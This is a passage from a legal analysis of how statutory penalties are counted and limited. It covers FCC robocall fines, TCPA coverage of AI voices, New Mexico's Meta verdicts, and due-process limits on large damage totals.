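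The government has collected almost none of this money. The table combines figures from the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), an earlier FCC report that Commsrisk quotes, and Fox News' *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It’s Collected $6,790*.

| Agency and period | Imposed or sought | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, up to 2019 | $208 million | $6,790 |
| Federal Trade Commission, 2004 to 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million |
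| FCC, January 2022 to November 2023 | At least $421 million | Nothing |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million | Nothing |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recovered about 8 percent of its total, while the FCC's first figure works out to about three cents collected for every $1,000 in fines. The two records aren't strictly comparable, because the FTC's total includes money it sought for fraud victims as well as penalties.

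One reason is that the FCC can't collect a fine itself. If the target doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue. In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that the target owes nothing unless the government wins a new jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). By the end of 2024 the FCC had referred ten unpaid robocall orders to the Justice Department. At least five are now more than five years old, so the government can no longer collect those fines unless it sued in time.

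The other reason is that many robocallers have few assets, or operate through a string of companies that can disappear. Large, established companies behave differently. In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million for mishandling customers' location data. The carriers paid before challenging the fines, although the Supreme Court later explained that they could have waited for a trial before paying. Some companies may now wait, which would make the Justice Department's willingness to sue more important.

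The FCC can also order phone companies to block a provider's traffic. It did this in October 2026 to Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). Blocking works even against a company that can't pay a fine, and it doesn't require counting the calls first.

### The cloned voice in New Hampshire

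Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to encourage them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message. The calls displayed the phone number of a local political operative who was not involved.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September under the Truth in Caller ID Act. The act bans using false caller information to defraud or cause harm, so the FCC could have fined him even if he had hired a human impersonator. The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, for breaking rules on verifying caller information. Lingo settled in August. In December the FCC referred Kramer's unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

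The League of Women Voters and three voters sued separately under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and state election law. Three companies settled, and Kramer never responded. A federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters, The Center Square reported. The TCPA allows at most $1,500 for a single violation, so part of each award was presumably for the other claims. Kramer said he would defy the order, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

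The private award totals $22,500 because only three recipients sued for damages. If 5,000 class members had each recovered $500 for one call, the total would have been $2.5 million. However, Kramer's refusal to pay suggests that a larger judgment might not have produced more money.

### Whether the TCPA covers AI voices

In February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice", which Congress wrote in 1991, covers human voices generated by current AI technology. An AI sales call therefore needs the recipient's consent, just as a recording does. That August, the FCC proposed also requiring callers to disclose that they are using AI.

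Many courts would once have treated the February ruling as binding. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private TCPA suits must interpret the statute themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not necessarily adopting it.

The decision quickly made the law less uniform. The FCC has treated text messages as calls since 2003. In February 2026, a federal court in Georgia held that people on the Do-Not-Call registry can't sue over texts, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims*. A court in Illinois reached the opposite conclusion in a case against a car dealership, according to Orrick's *Court allows putative class action to proceed* (2026). So the same campaign could cost $500 per text in one state and nothing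 in another, at least under this part of the act.

Consent rules are also less settled. FCC rules require written consent for automated marketing calls, while the statute requires only "prior express consent." In March 2026 a Maryland federal court rejected the stricter standard and dissolved a class it had earlier certified, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). If spoken consent is enough, a court may have to determine what each person said, and plaintiffs could rely less on the common evidence that makes these class actions easy.

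Courts do not yet appear to have ruled on whether a conversational AI agent uses an "artificial voice." They seem likely to uphold the FCC's reading, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. A company might have a better argument under the rule for home phones, which covers using such a voice "to deliver a message." It could say that an agent that listens and replies is having a conversation instead. The rule for mobile phones doesn't contain those words, so the argument would help little there.

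How a call begins may matter more. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a political text message with a video attached was a call, but not one made with a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to press play to hear anything. According to Kelley Drye, the court read the rule as covering only how a call is made or initiated. An AI agent that answers a company's customer service line would therefore seem to fall outside the rule, because the customer made the call. It is less clear whether the rule covers a call that a human employee dials and then hands to an AI.

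It is also unclear whether the developer of a model is liable for calls that its customers make with it. One TCPA complaint names both OpenAI and Twilio, whose software places calls and sends texts for other businesses. A commentator in the National Law Review put OpenAI's theoretical exposure at about $1 billion a day, or two million illegal calls or texts at $500 each, but that estimate rests on a personal guess about how often callers use OpenAI's models. *Krakauer* would not help the plaintiffs much, because Dish was liable for a contractor that sold Dish's own service under Dish's control, whereas a business that uses a language model to sell insurance is selling for itself.

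### Complaints, call volumes and deterrence

The FCC publishes the number of consumer complaints it receives about each part of the law. A single complaint can be counted under more than one part.

| Year | Automated calls and junk faxes | Do-Not-Call violations | False caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
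| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Do-Not-Call complaints fell by about 41 percent between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 26 percent in 2024. The government collected no FCC robocall fines from the start of 2022 through November 2023, so the fall is hard to attribute to collected fines. Private lawsuits, the threat of future fines, and better call blocking may have helped, and some people may have stopped complaining.

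People also complain about only a tiny share of illegal robocalls. Americans receive billions of these calls each month, according to *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* (Law360, November 2026). If they received even one billion a month in 2024, the FCC got about one complaint about automated calls and faxes for every 360,000 illegal calls. A small change in people's willingness to complain could easily hide a large change in the number of calls.

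At $500 per call, a billion calls a month would create $500 billion in monthly damages. Callers who expected to pay anything near that would stop, so the volume is good evidence that many of them don't expect to pay. It is much weaker evidence that fixed damages fail to deter companies that can be found and sued. These figures don't include the calls that companies decided not to make, such as when a bank cancels a calling campaign because its lawyers are worried about the TCPA.

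A more useful study would distinguish between calls made by identifiable companies with assets and calls made by anonymous operators, and compare both groups before and after a large award. The large chatbot companies belong in the first group, so they would probably respond to a penalty more like Dish than like Kramer.

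## Meta and state consumer-protection penalties

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is easy to find and can pay a large judgment. In 2026 it went to trial against state attorneys general in three cases, two in New Mexico's courts and one in federal court. In each, the states asked for a penalty per violation and counted violations by the number of people Meta had reached.

Both New Mexico cases used the Unfair Practices Act, which allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation. In the first case, jurors counted teenagers and arrived at $375 million. In the second, a different jury counted the expected audience of each misleading statement, which brought the maximum penalty to $219.5 billion in a state of about 2.1 million residents.

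### The child-safety verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had let its platforms become a "breeding ground" for child predators and had misled users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). In closing arguments, the state's lawyers asked for more than $2 billion. They based this on the 207,800 New Mexico teenagers who used the platforms each month, Kiowa County Press reported. At $5,000 per teenager for each of two claims, the total is $2.078 billion.

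On March 24, 2026, the jury found for the state on both claims. It found that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were and had engaged in unconscionable practices, which means taking advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. The jurors counted 37,500 users under each claim, for a total of 75,000 violations, and awarded $5,000 per violation.

The jurors therefore accepted the maximum penalty per violation but only 18 percent of the state's count of teenagers. One juror said afterward that the number of teenagers was a compromise. The jury in *Krakauer* instead took the number of calls from the records and adjusted the amount per call. The New Mexico jurors could have reached the same $375 million by counting all 207,800 teenagers under both claims and awarding about $902 per violation.

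Compromising on the penalty amount seems easier to defend than compromising on the number of teenagers affected, though both cost Meta the same. Reasonable people can disagree about how severe a penalty should be, but the number of teenagers is a question of fact, and choosing a figure halfway between two estimates doesn't make it more accurate. Counting each teenager once per claim, however many misleading messages they saw, seems sensible and is close to the *Jayhill* rule in California.

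A second phase of the trial, which did not involve counting violations, began in May. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order the responsible party to repair. In its final judgment on August 6, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for remedies aimed at young people's mental health and to make changes that the court will supervise for five years, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. That brought the total to $942 million.

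About 60 percent of the money came from a claim that didn't depend on the number of violations. California's complaint against OpenAI also asks for abatement, the legal term for this kind of repair. If the state proves that OpenAI's agents created a continuing danger to the public, abatement could be worth much more than $2,500 for each agent.

### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

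New Mexico filed its privacy case in 2021. It grew out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. Jurors examined 29 statements that the company and its executives made between 2010 and 2021 on five subjects: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation that the company promised after the scandal.

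On September 25, 2026, the jurors found 26 of the statements misleading, including a 2010 promise by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Facebook would never sell users' information. They also found unconscionable practices on all five subjects. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the state won 31 of the 34 questions on the verdict form. Those 31 appear to be the 26 statements plus the five subjects.

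The jurors could count a separate violation for each New Mexican whom a statement was reasonably expected to reach, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). The state didn't have to show that any particular person saw the statement or relied on it. The calculation was therefore

number of violations = audience of statement 1 + audience of statement 2 + … + audience of statement 26

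The total was 43,899,720. The jury added only five violations for the unconscionable practices, one per subject, though the March jury had counted 37,500 people under the same kind of claim.

The audience was all New Mexico residents for some of the 26 statements and only Facebook users for others, as Novak Jones explained in *New Mexico wants Meta to pay up to $40 billion in penalties* (2026). The jury's total therefore lies between 36.4 million, which is 26 times the 1.4 million New Mexicans who actively used Facebook, and 54.6 million, which is 26 times the state's population. Some accounts mistakenly describe the jury's total as the second calculation. If 10 or 11 statements reached every resident and the other 15 or 16 reached only users, the result would be about the jury's total. The true mixture may be more complicated, since the number of users presumably changed over 11 years.

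More than 18.1 million of the violations concerned Facebook's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on more than 350,000 New Mexicans. The jury therefore found about 50 such violations for each of those people.

Other ways of counting would have produced very different maximums from much the same evidence.

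| Unit of violation | Number of violations | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement, for everyone in its expected audience (the jury's method) | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |
| Each of the five subjects, for every resident | 10.5 million | $52.5 billion |
| Each resident once | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each Facebook user once | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Each resident whose data the firm may have taken | 350,000 | $1.75 billion |
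| Each misleading statement once | 26 | $130,000 |

The jury's method counts the average resident about 21 times. The court in *Jayhill* rejected this kind of multiplication in a case about encyclopedia salesmen. New Mexico's courts don't have to follow *Jayhill*, but if they did, the maximum penalty would be $10.5 billion, or $7 billion if only Facebook users counted. The $25 billion that the judge ordered would then be unlawful.

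There are some reasons to count the statements separately. An encyclopedia salesman makes all his false claims in one visit, while Facebook made these statements over 11 years and on different subjects. Someone the company misled about privacy in 2010 and about hate speech years later has two complaints. A company that repeats a promise after learning it can't keep it has also made a new decision to mislead people.

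The argument is weaker for several statements on the same subject. A user who already believed that Facebook was investigating suspicious apps was probably not much worse off for hearing it again. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the calculation involved a lot of duplicate counting. "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" he asked in Knauth and Novak Jones's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (2026). Counting each person once per subject would address much of his objection, but the maximum would still be $52.5 billion.

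### From $219.5 billion to $25 billion

The jury decided only the number of violations. Judge Francis Mathew then had to set the penalty for each, up to $5,000. On the day of the verdict, Torrez said he had told his lawyers to seek the maximum. At a hearing six days later, one of those lawyers, Randi McGinn, conceded that $5,000 per violation would make the total too large under constitutional due process.

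The state asked instead for $35 billion to $40 billion, or 16 to 18 percent of the maximum. McGinn said this would be enough to affect Meta's stock price, which she called the only language the company understands. She based the total mainly on what she thought would hurt a company of Meta's size, and could have defended the same total with half as many violations.

Meta asked for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion, or about $79 for each violation the jury found. In a later filing, it argued that the penalty the state wanted would drive legitimate businesses out of New Mexico, according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026).

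Mathew ruled on October 21 that the facts justified the maximum penalty under state law, which he calculated as $219,498,600,000, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). That figure covers only the misleading statements. The five unconscionable practices would have added $25,000. He then reduced the total to $25 billion, which is 11.4 percent of the maximum, or about $570 per violation.

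The judge's findings help explain why the penalty is so large. Hendricks reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026) that Facebook kept making its promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. After the scandal, it promised to tell users when an app had misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. The judge wrote that the company had "systematically broadcast" its falsehoods, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

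None of these findings explains why the right total is $25 billion rather than $15 billion or $35 billion. Some reduction was almost unavoidable once the state had conceded that the maximum was unconstitutional. Meta had also invoked the state and federal bans on excessive fines. The $570 penalty looks more like a result of the calculation than its starting point, since nobody seems to have argued that misleading one person once deserves about that much. The count may mainly have set a maximum so high that the judge could cut it by nearly 90 percent and still order one of the largest penalties ever imposed on an American company.

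The award is small compared with that ceiling, but it still comes to about $11,900 for each person in New Mexico, including people who have never had a Facebook account. The money would go to the state, which must spend it on schools and other capital projects, according to Torrez. Residents can still bring their own claims.

Interest accrues at 15 percent a year until Meta pays, which is $3.75 billion a year or about $10.3 million a day. Every 37 days, Meta owes more in new interest than the March jury's entire award. Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. Without compounding, interest over that time would be $11 billion to $15 billion, bringing the total to $36 billion to $40 billion, almost exactly what the state originally requested.

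Mathew postponed a decision on the other orders that the state wants, such as an independent monitor for the company.

### Does anyone have to have seen the statements?

Meta told ABC News on the day of the ruling that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection*, 2026). Its lawyer Matt Nicholson had already stated its main objection to the count at the October 1 hearing, which was that the jury had made no finding that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them" (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

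The state answered that Facebook's executives had made these promises in public and had deceived the entire population, including residents who didn't use Facebook. The Unfair Practices Act also helps the state because it covers statements that tend to deceive people, so a company can break it even if nobody believes what it says.

That is a good answer to the claim that Meta did nothing unlawful, but it doesn't settle how many times Meta broke the law. A misleading statement could be one violation even if nobody reads it. The only support for counting it as 2.1 million violations is that 2.1 million people might have read it.

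The court in *Olson* refused to take that step with newspaper circulation. New Mexico's method favors the state more than the one *Olson* rejected, because it includes people who had no Facebook account. But news organizations widely report what Zuckerberg says about privacy, whereas a real estate broker's newspaper advertisement attracts little attention.

The evidence might support the large audience for only some of the 26 statements. A promise Zuckerberg made during a national scandal could plausibly have reached most adults in the state, but a routine company post in 2010 seems less likely to have been noticed by more than a million New Mexicans. An appeals court could accept the jury's general approach and still send the case back for a better estimate of each statement's audience. The state might use page views, television ratings or a survey, although few people can reliably remember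 what they read 16 years ago.

Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks the weakest part of the judgment is the lack of proof that anyone saw the statements. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law cautioned that the penalty's size alone doesn't mean a court will overturn it, because the statute allows a penalty for each willful violation. Ormerod told Knauth and Novak Jones that if Meta loses in the state courts, it could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to hear its constitutional arguments.

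Meta also argues that the act doesn't protect people who weren't using Facebook at the time. Winning only that argument might not reduce the award, because with 1.4 million users and 26 statements, the maximum would still be $182 billion, more than seven times the award. The objection about proof could help Meta far more, because it could reduce the count to the people the state can show received each statement.

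Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech." That seems an unfair description of the verdict, since the penalty applies only to statements the jury found willfully misleading. But counting an expected audience is a problem, because a blog post that hardly anyone read can cost as much as a televised promise if a jury assumes both reached every resident. A cautious company might respond by publishing less about its policies, including accurate information.

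### The same method applied to a chatbot company

The states suing OpenAI also accuse it of misleading the public about safety, so their lawyers have reason to study New Mexico's method. Florida has about 23 million residents and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted one misleading statement about ChatGPT as a separate violation for each resident, the maximum penalty would be about $230 billion, or $2.3 trillion for ten such statements.

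That calculation uses neither the number of conversations nor the failure rate. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10 percent of relevant conversations and another in 0.1 percent, and both companies falsely promise that it never happens. Under New Mexico's method, the two companies have the same exposure, although the first has harmed far more people. A state would need only the statements, some proof that they were misleading, and a census population estimate, not the chat logs.

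This makes the state's case much easier to prove, but it gives the company a poor incentive. Reducing dangerous replies from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would prevent most of the harm without lowering the maximum penalty. Changing the promise from "never" to "rarely" would take almost no effort and might remove the exposure to penalties entirely. A judge with discretion over the amount could correct for this by examining the actual failures, as Mathew did when he considered how many apps had misused data.

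### The federal case and the August settlement

In mid-August 2026, a federal trial involving 29 attorneys general was about to begin, according to Gioino's *New Mexico’s attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws* (2026). The attorneys general accused Meta of designing its platforms to be addictive and of misleading the public about the harm to young users.

Four of the states sought $1.4 trillion in penalties, based on an estimate of how many young people had used the platforms. Meta's estimate of the penalties was $4 million, and the judge criticized both. The states' figure was 350,000 times Meta's, and disagreement about how badly Meta behaved could not explain a gap that large.

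Neither estimate seems plausible as a penalty. The United States has about 73 million children, and even if all of them had lived in those four states, $1.4 trillion would be about $19,000 per child. The states must have relied on some combination of high statutory sums, many years of users, and several violations per user. Meta's figure is just as hard to defend as a measure of harm to young people. At $5,000 per violation, it would cover 800 violations across four states, while the New Mexico jury had found 75,000 in one small state.

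The two sides settled during the trial, so the court never determined a final number of violations. The Alaska Attorney General (2026) announced on August 26 that the settlement was worth $17.1 billion and resolved claims about addictive features and harm to children. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* gives the same figure, but the Associated Press reported $18 billion and said that the agreement also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica.

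The $18 billion figure most likely combines two agreements. Hendricks reported that Meta also paid $459 million over the summer to resolve privacy cases brought by 46 states and two territories. Together with the $17.1 billion, that makes about $17.56 billion, which rounds to $18 billion. *Meta Fined $25 Billion by New Mexican Court for Violating Privacy*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also mentions that Meta settled several Cambridge Analytica suits in August. For the child-safety agreement alone, $17.1 billion is the better figure because it comes from the attorneys general, who were parties to it. Alaska's announcement describes the payment as "up to" $17 billion, so Meta could end up paying less.

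New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the child-safety settlement. The states that joined have roughly 316 million residents, so the payment comes to about $54 per person. That is close to what Meta paid per resident in Texas and Illinois over face recognition, though this case concerned different conduct. Three similar figures are somewhat less likely to be a coincidence than two.

Meta's privacy penalties are much less consistent in size. In March 2026, California agreed to accept a $50 million civil penalty from the company over claims that Facebook had deceived users about their control of their data, according to PPC Land (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had imposed a $5 billion privacy penalty on the company in 2019.

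| Privacy penalty | Amount | Approximate amount per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, 2019 | $5 billion | $15 |
| California, March 2026 | $50 million | $1.30 |
| 46 states and two territories, summer 2026 | $459 million | Less than $2 |
| New Mexico, October 2026 | $25 billion | $11,900 |

New Mexico's judgment is 54 times what the 46 states received together. Nothing suggests that Facebook treated New Mexicans thousands of times worse than Californians. New Mexico won at trial, and the method of counting then allowed an award far larger than any other state had received. When Meta complained at the October hearing about the size of the state's request, Mathew said that parties who go to trial "roll the dice." New Mexico has not collected the money and may lose much of it on appeal. If the courts cut the penalty to the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed, it would still be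 about $1,640 per resident.

### Comparing the three cases

| | New Mexico, child safety | New Mexico, privacy | Four states, federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of violation | Each affected user, once per claim | Each statement, for everyone in its expected audience | Based on estimated young users; never decided |
| Number of violations | 75,000 | 43.9 million | Never decided |
| Sum per violation | $5,000 | About $570 | None set |
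| Penalty | $375 million | $25 billion | None; a wider group of states settled for $17.1 billion |
| Share of the maximum for the violations found | 100% | 11.4% | Not applicable |
| Share of what the states first sought | 18% | 11.4% | At most 1.2% |

The 1.2 percent compares the whole multistate settlement with the four states' $1.4 trillion claim, so those four states' own share must be smaller.

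As the count grew, Meta had to pay less per violation or a smaller share of the claim. The jury in the child-safety case could award the full $5,000 per violation because it had kept the number of users low. In the privacy case, Mathew had 585 times as many violations to penalize and awarded about a ninth as much for each, so the total penalty was still 67 times the child-safety penalty.

This ratio comes mainly from the choice to count 37,500 affected users in one case and the potential audience of every statement in the other. A difference in harm is unlikely to explain it. The child-safety case concerned predators and teenagers' mental health, which most people would probably consider at least as serious as misleading statements about data.

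Torrez wants the legislature to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act, noting that the state has not adjusted the $5,000 maximum for inflation in more than 50 years. A higher maximum would make sense for a case with a few dozen violations. But in the privacy case, doubling it would have raised the exposure from $219.5 billion to $439 billion, and the state had already conceded that the lower figure was unconstitutional. The legislature could do more good by defining a violation, for example as one person misled about one subject, and by specifying what the state must prove about who received the statement.

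## Constitutional limits on the total

The US Constitution limits penalties in two main ways. Its due process clauses bar awards that are severe, oppressive and out of proportion to the offense, whether the money goes to a government or to private people. The Excessive Fines Clause bars grossly disproportionate fines, but it covers only money owed to a government. Meta can therefore use both against New Mexico's $25 billion judgment, while a company that loses a class action has to rely on due process.

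These limits matter most when a statute gives the judge no other way to reduce the total. An Illinois judge can award less under BIPA because the damages are discretionary. The TCPA's $500 per robocall is a minimum, and the $1,000 in California's SB 243 seems to be one too.

### A 66-cent overcharge

The leading due process case is about train fares. In June 1915 a railroad in Arkansas charged two sisters 66 cents each more than state law allowed. The law let an overcharged passenger recover a penalty of $50 to $300. Each sister won back her 66 cents, along with a $25 lawyer's fee and a $75 penalty, which was about 114 times the overcharge.

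In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919), the railroad argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the $75 penalty was out of proportion to the loss. Justice Willis Van Devanter rejected the comparison. He wrote that the penalty punished a breach of public law, so the legislature could fit it to "the public wrong rather than the private injury," even though a passenger collected it. A penalty violates due process only if it is obviously unreasonable and so harsh as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense." The Court upheld this penalty, given the public's interest in uniform fares and the "numberless opportunities" a railroad has to overcharge.

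The railroad also argued that the penalties were so severe that it didn't dare to challenge the official fare in court. The Court agreed that a state must provide a safe way to test a rule before penalties accumulate, but found that the railroad had ignored the one available, which was to sue the state's railroad commission and ask a judge to suspend the penalties in the meantime. A chatbot company that doubts whether a new law covers its product may need the same protection, since every conversation it holds while waiting for an answer could add to its potential penalties.

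In *Williams*, the Court considered only two overcharges. If the railroad had overcharged a million passengers by 66 cents each, it would have gained $660,000 and owed $75 million. The Court didn't decide whether that total would be constitutional, and courts have disagreed about it since large class actions made such totals possible.

### The guideposts for punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant. The Supreme Court has reviewed them much more strictly than it reviewed the penalty in *Williams*. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million award to a man whose new car was worth $4,000 less because BMW had repainted it without telling him. The Court gave three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the actual harm, and the civil penalties available for comparable conduct.

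*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. The Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million where compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would survive. It allowed for higher ratios where the harm was small, but 114 to 1 would still look doubtful.

Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, wants courts to draw on these cases when they review statutory damages, so that companies know what to expect. The Sixth Circuit refused in 2007 to apply the guideposts to a copyright award until the Supreme Court did so itself. The Eighth Circuit gave fuller reasons for refusing in *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012). The court reasoned that the guideposts exist partly to ensure fair warning, and people can already find the sum in the statute. Comparing the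 award with actual harm makes little sense when the legislature fixed a sum because the harm was hard to measure. The award also can't be usefully compared with the authorized civil penalties, because statutory damages are those penalties.

Those are good reasons when there are few violations. The point about warning is weaker for a chatbot, because a robocaller knows the amount owed per call and roughly how many calls it is making, while an AI company may know the amount per violation but not know that a new release breaks the law in 2 percent of conversations.

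### The sum per violation or the total

Appeals courts also disagree about which amount to test. According to the Congressional Research Service, some have held or suggested that a total can be unconstitutional even when the amount per violation is not, while others have suggested that only the amount per violation matters. The Supreme Court does not appear to have taken up the question since.

*Thomas-Rasset* is an unusual test because the number of violations never changed. Jammie Thomas-Rasset had shared 24 songs on a file-sharing network. Three successive juries awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. The trial judge cut the last award to $54,000, or $2,250 per song. The Eighth Circuit restored the $222,000 award, or $9,250 per song. It said that both the total and the amount per song were relevant, but that a case over 24 songs gave it no reason to worry about an extremely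 large number of violations.

The Seventh Circuit issued the strongest appellate opinion for testing only the amount per violation rather than the total. The federal government and four states had sued Dish Network over telemarketing, separately from the *Krakauer* class action. After a five-week trial, the judge found more than 65 million violations and ordered Dish to pay $280 million. In *United States v. Dish Network L.L.C.*, Judge Frank Easterbrook (2020) was unsympathetic to the complaint that this was too much, reasoning that a company whose maximum penalty is enormous only because it broke the law so often has itself to blame.

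TCPAWorld's *Seventh Circuit Court of Appeal (Mostly) Affirms Judgment Against Dish* (2020) puts the award against Dish at about $4 per violation. If an unwanted call does $1 of harm, the award is four times the harm, a ratio that might be constitutional even under *State Farm*. The appeals court suggested that the amount was constitutional, according to JD Supra's *Seventh Circuit Remands $280 Million TCPA Penalty Against DISH Network, LLC*.

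The Seventh Circuit vacated the $280 million telemarketing award against Dish because of how the trial judge had calculated it. She had set the total at 20 percent of one year's profits, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Seventh Circuit Orders Reassessment of $280M Award Against Dish for TCPA Violations* (2020). The appeals court told her to start with the harm and then apply a multiplier. Before she did, Dish settled for $210 million, of which $126 million went to the United States, according to the Justice Department's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*.

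Starting with harm makes sense when the harm can be estimated, but the old difficulty returns when it can't, as with a missing chatbot disclosure. The court's instruction would also make it hard to defend the request by New Mexico's lawyers for an amount that would move Meta's stock price, although a federal appeals court in Chicago doesn't bind New Mexico's judges.

### *Wakefield v. ViSalus*

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of customers and "promoters." When people left, the company tried to win them back by phone, and by 2015 it had an automated system that could place tens of thousands of calls. Lori Wakefield, who had quit in 2013, received five recorded messages at home in April 2015 and sued that October.

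At its 2019 trial, ViSalus presented no evidence. The jury found that it had placed 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and at $500 each the damages came to $925,220,000. Nearly two months later, the FCC retroactively excused ViSalus from the written-consent rule it had broken. The company had asked for the waiver long before the trial, but it had also told the court that it wouldn't use consent as a defense. Neither the trial judge nor the appeals court let it raise that defense later.

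The trial judge also refused to reduce the award, reasoning that Congress had chosen $500 and that due process didn't require him to examine the total. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in October 2022, holding in *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* that the *Williams* test can apply to a total even when the sum per violation is constitutional. Judge Richard Tallman noted that the 1919 Court had considered the law's public purpose and how often railroads could break it, and so had not viewed the "offense" narrowly as one overcharge.

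He mainly argued that multiplication can change an award's purpose. A fixed sum combines compensation, deterrence and punishment, and statutes seldom specify how much of it serves each purpose. Once the total is enough to compensate everyone and deter, anything more can only punish. He was more concerned because the TCPA imposes liability without fault and the plaintiffs could not quantify their losses. The second reason is a little odd, because difficulty in measuring loss is also a standard reason for fixing a sum.

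Judge Tallman declined to apply *Gore* and *State Farm* directly. Instead he told the trial judge to use seven factors from an earlier case about farm workers:

- the amount each plaintiff would receive
- the total award
- the nature and persistence of the violations
- how culpable the defendant was
- awards in similar cases
- whether the violations were substantive or technical
- the circumstances of the case

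He also warned that a total would fail this test "only very rarely." Congress could have capped class awards under the TCPA, as it did for debt collectors, whose class-action liability is limited to the lesser of $500,000 or 1 percent of net worth. A judge who reduces totals too readily would be adding a cap that Congress left out.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Klotz reports that in February 2024 the trial judge again put off the constitutional question and ordered the parties to notify class members and process their claims first. If 15 percent or fewer claimed, the judge thought a constitutional problem was unlikely, and he might return some or all of the unclaimed money to ViSalus. Klotz points out that the judge never explained why 15 percent of the award, about $139 million, would be acceptable. No ruling on the constitutional question appears to have followed.

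This approach works only if most people don't ask for their money. If a court paid chatbot users directly, as Judge Eagles did with most of the *Krakauer* class, the constitutional question would be much harder to avoid.

### How far judges have cut awards

In *Golan v. FreeEats.com, Inc.*, a 2019 opinion by Judge Steven Grasz, the Eighth Circuit had already approved a large reduction in robocall damages. The marketing company ccAdvertising had placed 3,242,493 calls in one week to promote a film. At $500 per call, the damages came to $1,621,246,500, according to Severson & Werson. The trial judge cut them to $10 per call, or about $32 million.

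Mintz's *TCPA Class Action Update* (2019) emphasizes that the company had reasonably believed it had consent to call. The court also considered that the campaign was short and that most people heard little of the message, with only about 7 percent of calls reaching the question about the film. These are reasons to think $1.6 billion was too much, but they don't explain why $10 per call was right when Congress had set a minimum 50 times higher.

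A case about the drink Joint Juice produced a somewhat better explanation. Premier Nutrition had marketed it as good for joints, and a jury found this deceptive. New Yorkers had bought 166,249 units for about $1.49 million. New York sets minimum damages of $50 for deceptive practices and $500 for false advertising, and the buyers asked for both on every unit, or about $91 million. In 2022 the trial judge, Richard Seeborg, relied on *State Farm* and awarded only the $50 per unit, or $8.3 million in total.

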